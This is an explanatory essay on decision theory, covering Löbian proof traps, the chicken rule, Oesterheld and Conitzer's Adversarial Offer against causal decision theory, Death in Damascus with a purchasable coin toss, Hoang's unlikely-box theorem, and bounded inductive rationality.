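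Suppose an opponent demands $1,000 from an agent but has no way of harming it if it refuses. The opponent's program searches for a proof of the statement "if the agent refuses, it loses $1,000,000". If a proof exists, the program will find it, and the agent will rely on it and pay. The statement will then be true because the agent doesn't refuse. The agent's formal system can therefore prove, by working through the two programs, that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the statement has a proof. The program finds it, and the agent pays the $1,000.

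The oracle that trolls an agent with selected theorems also states only truths, but its theorems are true however the agent responds. Slepnev's opponent relies on the agent's payment to make its claim true. It also has to know how the agent searches for proofs, because the agent must find the misleading proof before it finds a proof that refusing costs nothing.

### Repairs and their costs

Nesov proposed a repair that people call "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering any payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. The proof's conclusion would then be false, which can't happen in a system that proves only truths. So no such proof exists, and the agent never relies on a payoff derived from one.

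The rule also blocks Slepnev's trap. The system can't rule out that the agent would first find a proof that it won't refuse, and then refuse. So the system can no longer prove that the agent would pay after finding the misleading statement, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

The drawback is that the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen also finds it unclear whether an agent that could delete the rule would keep it, so the repair might not be reflectively consistent. The agent also needs to know whether a proof of any length exists, which no ordinary program can always determine. In the model, the agent has a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that answers such questions.

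A careful search order can achieve the same result. For each action, Benson-Tilsen's agent tests possible payoffs one at a time and keeps the first one it can prove. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent's choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the first payoff it tests for that action. For example, the agent takes the $5 if it first tests $5 for taking the $5 and $0 for taking the $10, but it takes the $10 if it first tests $10 for both.

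Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of order guarantees the best available payoff whatever the true payoffs are. For every action, the agent has to start with a payoff at least as high as any it could get. If it could prove that it would never take some action, it would also prove that this action earned the top payoff. It would then have to choose that action, contradicting the first proof, unless another action really did earn as much. This order is therefore another form of the chicken rule, and an agent of this kind can't be sure of doing well without it.

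The agent could also ask how well any program with a given policy would do, instead of asking about itself. If outcomes depend only on behaviour, this gives the right payoffs without supposing anything false about the agent. But Benson-Tilsen wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by reasoning about their own code, and this method avoids such reasoning.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it won't take an action gives that action zero probability, so ordinary conditional probability doesn't define what to expect if the agent takes it. Benson-Tilsen considers having the agent immediately take any such action, but in one framework this might only give the action an infinitesimal probability. Some uncertainty about what other beliefs imply might let an agent reason coherently about choices it won't make, but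 Benson-Tilsen doesn't have a theory of how.

Adding a little randomness gives every action a positive probability, but an EDT agent can still go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and the agent then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If an EDT agent believes that it almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is strong evidence that a cosmic ray has hit it, so it expects to lose $900 overall. It therefore takes the $1, which confirms its belief about itself. CDT and FDT agents take the $100, because their choice doesn't affect whether a cosmic ray hits them.

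## What if the predictor sets its offers by the agent's beliefs about its own choice?

An EDT agent that expects to take the $1 has a reason to take it. But for a CDT agent, expecting to do one thing can be a reason to do another, and a seller who can foresee the agent's choice can make money from this.

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call their version Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted you wouldn't buy, so both contain $3 if she predicted you would buy neither. You and the seller believe her prediction is 75% accurate, and you have no coin or other device whose result she can't foresee.

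Whichever box you buy has a 25% chance of holding $3, so paying $1 for it loses you 25 cents on average, while refusing loses nothing. EDT recommends refusing, although it can be exploited in XOR blackmail. UDT and functional decision theory also recommend refusing, because a policy of buying loses money.

### Why CDT buys a box

A CDT agent can't affect yesterday's prediction, so it values a box by how likely the box was to be full before it takes its own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would buy nothing, B1 and B2. They add up to 1. B1 is full unless the seller predicted B1, and likewise for B2, so

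P(B1 is full) = p₀ + p₂

P(B2 is full) = p₀ + p₁.

The two probabilities add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. A box with at least an even chance of holding $3 is worth at least $1.50, so the agent expects a profit of at least 50 cents from buying it for $1. The agent therefore always finds a box worth buying, whatever probabilities it starts with.

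Once the agent has paid, its purchase is evidence about the seller's prediction. The agent now agrees with her that the box is worth 75 cents, and it wishes it had bought the other one.

Here the agent could have walked away without losing anything, which weakens the usual defence of CDT in Newcomb's problem, that the predictor rewards irrationality. The seller also has a motive to look for CDT agents. An earlier post, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, sketched a more general way to exploit a CDT agent when it values an act differently than EDT would.

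### Paying to avoid your own choice

The seller can turn this average loss into a certain one. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells you she will cancel the offer if you pay her 20 cents. You can't commit on Monday to what you will do on Tuesday.

On Monday, a CDT agent forecasts Tuesday's choice as it would any other fact about the world. It knows that it will buy a box, though perhaps not which one, and that this box will have a 25% chance of being full. It expects to lose 25 cents, so it pays 20 cents to avoid the offer, even though it would have lost nothing by refusing to pay on Monday and refusing to buy a box on Tuesday.

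Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an agent also pays if it follows EDT on Monday but knows it will follow CDT on Tuesday, so the trouble comes from Tuesday's choice.

This isn't yet a proper Dutch book, because the seller knows what she predicted and the agent doesn't. She can give up that advantage by having someone else make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to her closed.

A defender could answer that reasonable agents sometimes disagree with their later selves. A CDT agent's willingness to commit also changes once a predictor has scanned it, but the scan explains that change, and no comparable event happens between Monday and Tuesday. The agent could also use CDT to choose a single plan for both days. It would then never pay the 20 cents, because keeping the money and buying no box is better than paying, whatever the boxes contain, but it would still buy a box on Tuesday.

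### Deliberating until beliefs settle

The proof that CDT buys a box uses the agent's beliefs before deliberation. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz prefers a form of CDT that requires the chosen option to have the highest expected value at the time of choice. By then, the agent has learned something about the prediction from its own leanings.

Suppose you are sure to buy one of the boxes and think it 60% likely to be B1. If the seller is right 75% of the time and predicts the other box whenever she is wrong, the chance that she predicted B1 is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55%. B1 then has an expected profit of 35 cents and B2 of 65 cents, so you lean towards B2. But as you become more likely to buy B2, the expected profit from B1 rises. Your beliefs settle only when you think you are equally likely to buy either box, and each then has an expected profit of 50 cents.

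On Schwarz's view, you should remain undecided, and something other than deliberation must break the tie. If the seller can't foresee how the tie will break, your box is full half the time and you make 50 cents on average. You then have no reason to pay on Monday, and you do better than an EDT agent, which buys nothing. If she can foresee it, neither a choice nor indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks that not buying is intuitively better than buying in that case, but he could understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle the question.

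This defence shows that CDT doesn't have to recommend the purchase. But the seller's 75% accuracy is meant to hold for whichever box you buy, so a tie-break that she can't foresee changes the problem. In the problem as stated, Schwarz's CDT agent has no stable option.

The seller only needs to predict which box the agent will buy slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by filling boxes with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, for example, she could use $2.10. The CDT agent would then expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average.

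People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. Suppose you win $6 when you beat such a program and lose $5 when it beats you. By the same kind of proof, at least one of your three throws must have an expected gain of at least 33 cents before you take your own choice into account. But at the reported rate, you would lose an average of about 79 cents per round that isn't a tie.

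*When to take one box, when to take two* defends CDT but argues that statistical patterns in people's behaviour would be enough to make a Newcomb predictor usefully accurate, without any new technology. Denying that such predictors are possible is therefore a poor defence of CDT. This defence is even weaker when the agent is a deterministic computer program, because a seller with a copy of the source code can run it to predict the agent's choice.

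### Buying a coin toss

If the seller can foresee how you break ties, it may be worth paying for a tie-break that she can't foresee. Philosophers usually discuss this using Death in Damascus, a case that Gibbard and Harper introduced. Death tells you that he has an appointment with you tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. He chose the city long ago by predicting where you would be, and his predictions are very reliable. Whichever city you settle on, you should expect to find him there, so the other looks safer.

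In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant who offers, for a small fee, to toss a fair coin that decides where you go. Death can foresee whether you will buy the toss but not how the coin will land.

If survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the fee for tossing the coin is d, then the toss is worth 5 − d. A CDT agent that assigns probability p to Death being in Damascus values Aleppo at 10p and Damascus at 10(1 − p). The larger of these is always at least 5, so CDT never recommends the coin, however small the fee. The same reasoning led the agent to buy a box.

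An EDT agent compares the coin with what happens to people who choose for themselves. If Death is right about them with probability a, choosing a city is worth 10(1 − a), so the coin is worth its price if

d < 10a − 5.

At 99% accuracy, you should pay up to 4.9 for the coin, almost half the value of your life. The limit falls to 2.5 at 75% accuracy and to zero at 50%.

The formula assumes that Death can foresee how you would choose without the coin. A blog post on Ahmed's case, *Dicing with death*, compares the average results when Death can foresee more or less than this. It first supposes that a CDT agent stays evenly undecided until something breaks the tie.

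| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin but not the tie-break | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only in the third case, which is Ahmed's. The post adds that CDT doesn't really recommend indecision there. If you are undecided, you can be sure that you will die, so going to either city looks better than staying undecided. But tossing the coin isn't stable either. If the fee were both your arms and you were sure you would pay it, going straight to Aleppo would give you the same even chance of survival and let you keep your arms. So CDT seems to have no answer unless one adds a rule for choosing among unstable options. The post's own measure ranks the coin first.

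In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu doubts that Ahmed's case is possible. Lu argues that Death can't rely on records of your past, because you have never been in this situation before. He could simulate your deliberation, but this would only tell him that you end up evenly undecided. That may be right about a person whose ties break at random, but it isn't right about a deterministic program, because anyone who runs the whole program also runs its tie-break.

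Lu also argues that the coin's appeal comes from a confusion, and compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and you have a gadget that randomises your kick but leaves a small scar. In the first case the goalkeeper reads your movements as you kick, and you should use the gadget. In the second he decides which way to dive when you step onto the pitch, then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then only give you a scar. But if he saves 99% of deliberate kicks with his eyes shut, people who use the gadget score half the time, while the others score once in a hundred. The second case will mainly convince readers who already think that a finished prediction is irrelevant to what you should do. Lu grants that CDT agents would do badly if Death had these powers, but blames the situation rather than the theory.

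### When the predictor punishes randomising

A coin toss that the seller couldn't predict would also help in Adversarial Offer. If the toss decided which box you bought, you would make at least 50 cents on average as long as one box was full, so the coin would be worth up to 50 cents to someone who would otherwise refuse to buy. But a CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying whichever box it thinks is better, so it may well break ties alphabetically and remain predictable.

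The seller could respond by leaving both boxes empty for buyers she predicts will toss a coin, even if she can't predict how it will land. You would then lose the full dollar. An EDT agent would go back to refusing, and a CDT agent might refuse too if it suspected that both boxes were empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a version in which CDT agents lose money again. The seller fills the boxes as usual, but watches the buyer and removes the money if she sees a coin toss. A CDT agent won't toss a coin, because doing so would now cause the seller to remove the money. It picks a box directly, as in the original game, and loses 25 cents on average.

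Requiring a choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either. None of the original options is ratifiable, since an agent that knew it would buy one box would prefer the other, and an agent that knew it would refuse would expect both boxes to be full. Tossing a coin to choose between the boxes is ratifiable if the seller can't predict the outcome, unless she leaves the boxes empty for anyone she expects to toss. Randomising is therefore a good defence only against a predictor that can't detect it or can't act on it.

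### Doing without a single set of credences

The remaining defence is that the agent can't have the probabilities the proof needs. Lu reports that philosophers disagree about this. Isaac Levi held that an agent can't coherently assign probabilities to its own options while deliberating, while Alan Hájek argues that deliberation requires them. The proof uses probabilities only for the seller's predictions, but those predictions track the agent's choices, so it is hard to see how the agent could have probabilities for the predictions and not for the choices.

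If Levi is right that an agent can't assign probabilities to its own choices while deliberating, the proof can't begin. That alone doesn't give the agent a reason to refuse the offer, because ordinary CDT can't compare expected values without those probabilities.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest filling the gap by having the agent keep several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that makes it look worst. B1 is probably empty on one distribution and B2 on another, so the agent refuses both. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that earns $1,000 more on every distribution. In Death in Damascus, the same rule can recommend the coin whenever d is below 10a − 5, since each city's worst case is that Death probably expects the agent there.

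This seems to be the most successful defence, because it avoids the loss even when the agent is predictable. However, the agent may turn down two bets even though at least one of them is good on any single set of probabilities. The defence also changes CDT substantially, and Oesterheld and Conitzer count it as a substantial change. They call their case a "devastating counterexample" only to the orthodox theory.

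### A prize in an unlikely box

A predictor that can read the agent's probabilities doesn't need to forecast what the agent will do. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) proves a theorem about such a predictor by separating the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides.

The agent must choose one of n boxes. The agent is certain that the predictor has the same data and starting probabilities as it does, and can therefore calculate the probability the agent assigns to choosing each box. These n probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/n or less. The predictor puts a prize in the lowest-numbered box with a probability of 1/n or less and leaves the others empty.

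The agent can work out which box has the prize, so it knows that any other choice is bad. But it gave itself at most a 1/n chance of choosing that box, and so at least a 1 − 1/n chance of choosing badly, which is 90% with ten boxes. Knowing where the prize is doesn't help, because if that knowledge made the agent likely to choose the box, its probability of choosing it would be above 1/n and the prize would be somewhere else.

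The agent doesn't necessarily fail at a rate of 1 − 1/n. The part that decides might take the right box every time, even if the part that forms beliefs assigns that a low probability. The theorem also requires the agent to assign a nonzero probability to taking each box, because the expected reward from an act with zero probability is undefined.

Hoang values each option by the reward you should expect given that you choose it, as EDT does, so the difficulty isn't specific to CDT. The agent also pays nothing to play, so it can only miss a prize. Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee that an agent always chooses the option with the highest expected reward by its own beliefs. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, an idealised learning agent, because AIXI's framework doesn't let the environment base rewards on how sure AIXI is of its own next action. A predictor that can examine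 the agent violates that assumption.

### Learning which promises to trust

An agent could instead learn which advice leads to high rewards when followed, without asking what reward each option would have given. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops this idea for agents with limited computing power that face one decision after another.

A simpler adversarial offer has two options. One pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain ½, and 0 if it doesn't. A deterministic agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was going to take and what both would pay. The option it wasn't going to take would always pay more, so no such agent can always choose the better option.

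The agent in their theory makes a choice in each round and estimates its reward. It also consults a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two requirements:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall of rewards against promises in those tests grows without limit.

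The hypothesis "take the certain ½, and expect ½" always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate is always at least ½. The agent can't overestimate in the long run, so it must earn at least ½ on average. The other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the certain ½ in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A hypothesis that recommends the other option and promises 1 falls short by 1 at every test, so the agent may reject it.

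Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose some option in every round guarantees at least a certain reward, and the agent's efficient hypotheses can identify that option and calculate the guarantee. Then the agent's average reward is, in the limit, at least the average guarantee. They describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. In Adversarial Offer, an agent that refuses is guaranteed to lose nothing, so if the agent met the seller every day, it would eventually stop losing money on average.

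An agent of this kind can also learn to value bets on the binary digits of pi. If it can't predict distant digits better than chance, it learns to assign a value of one half to a bet that pays 1 when the digit is 1.

The protection limits the average loss per round, but not the total loss. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a 50-cent profit from buying a box, the agent must keep testing it forever. If the agent tested it 1,000 times in a million rounds, at an average loss of 25 cents per test, it would lose $250 in total, but only 0.025 cents per round. Under the theory, the agent also pursues the reward in the current round, unlike in the slower learning that might lead an agent to refuse a repeated demand. The theory therefore gives the agent no reason to pay Omega once the digit has turned out to be unfavorable.

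The theory doesn't determine how an agent should respond to a single offer. Both requirements concern what happens over infinitely many rounds, so an agent could buy a box the first time, or the first thousand times, and still satisfy them. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, and say that no theory could determine the odds at which a limited reasoner should bet on an unsolved conjecture such as Goldbach's.
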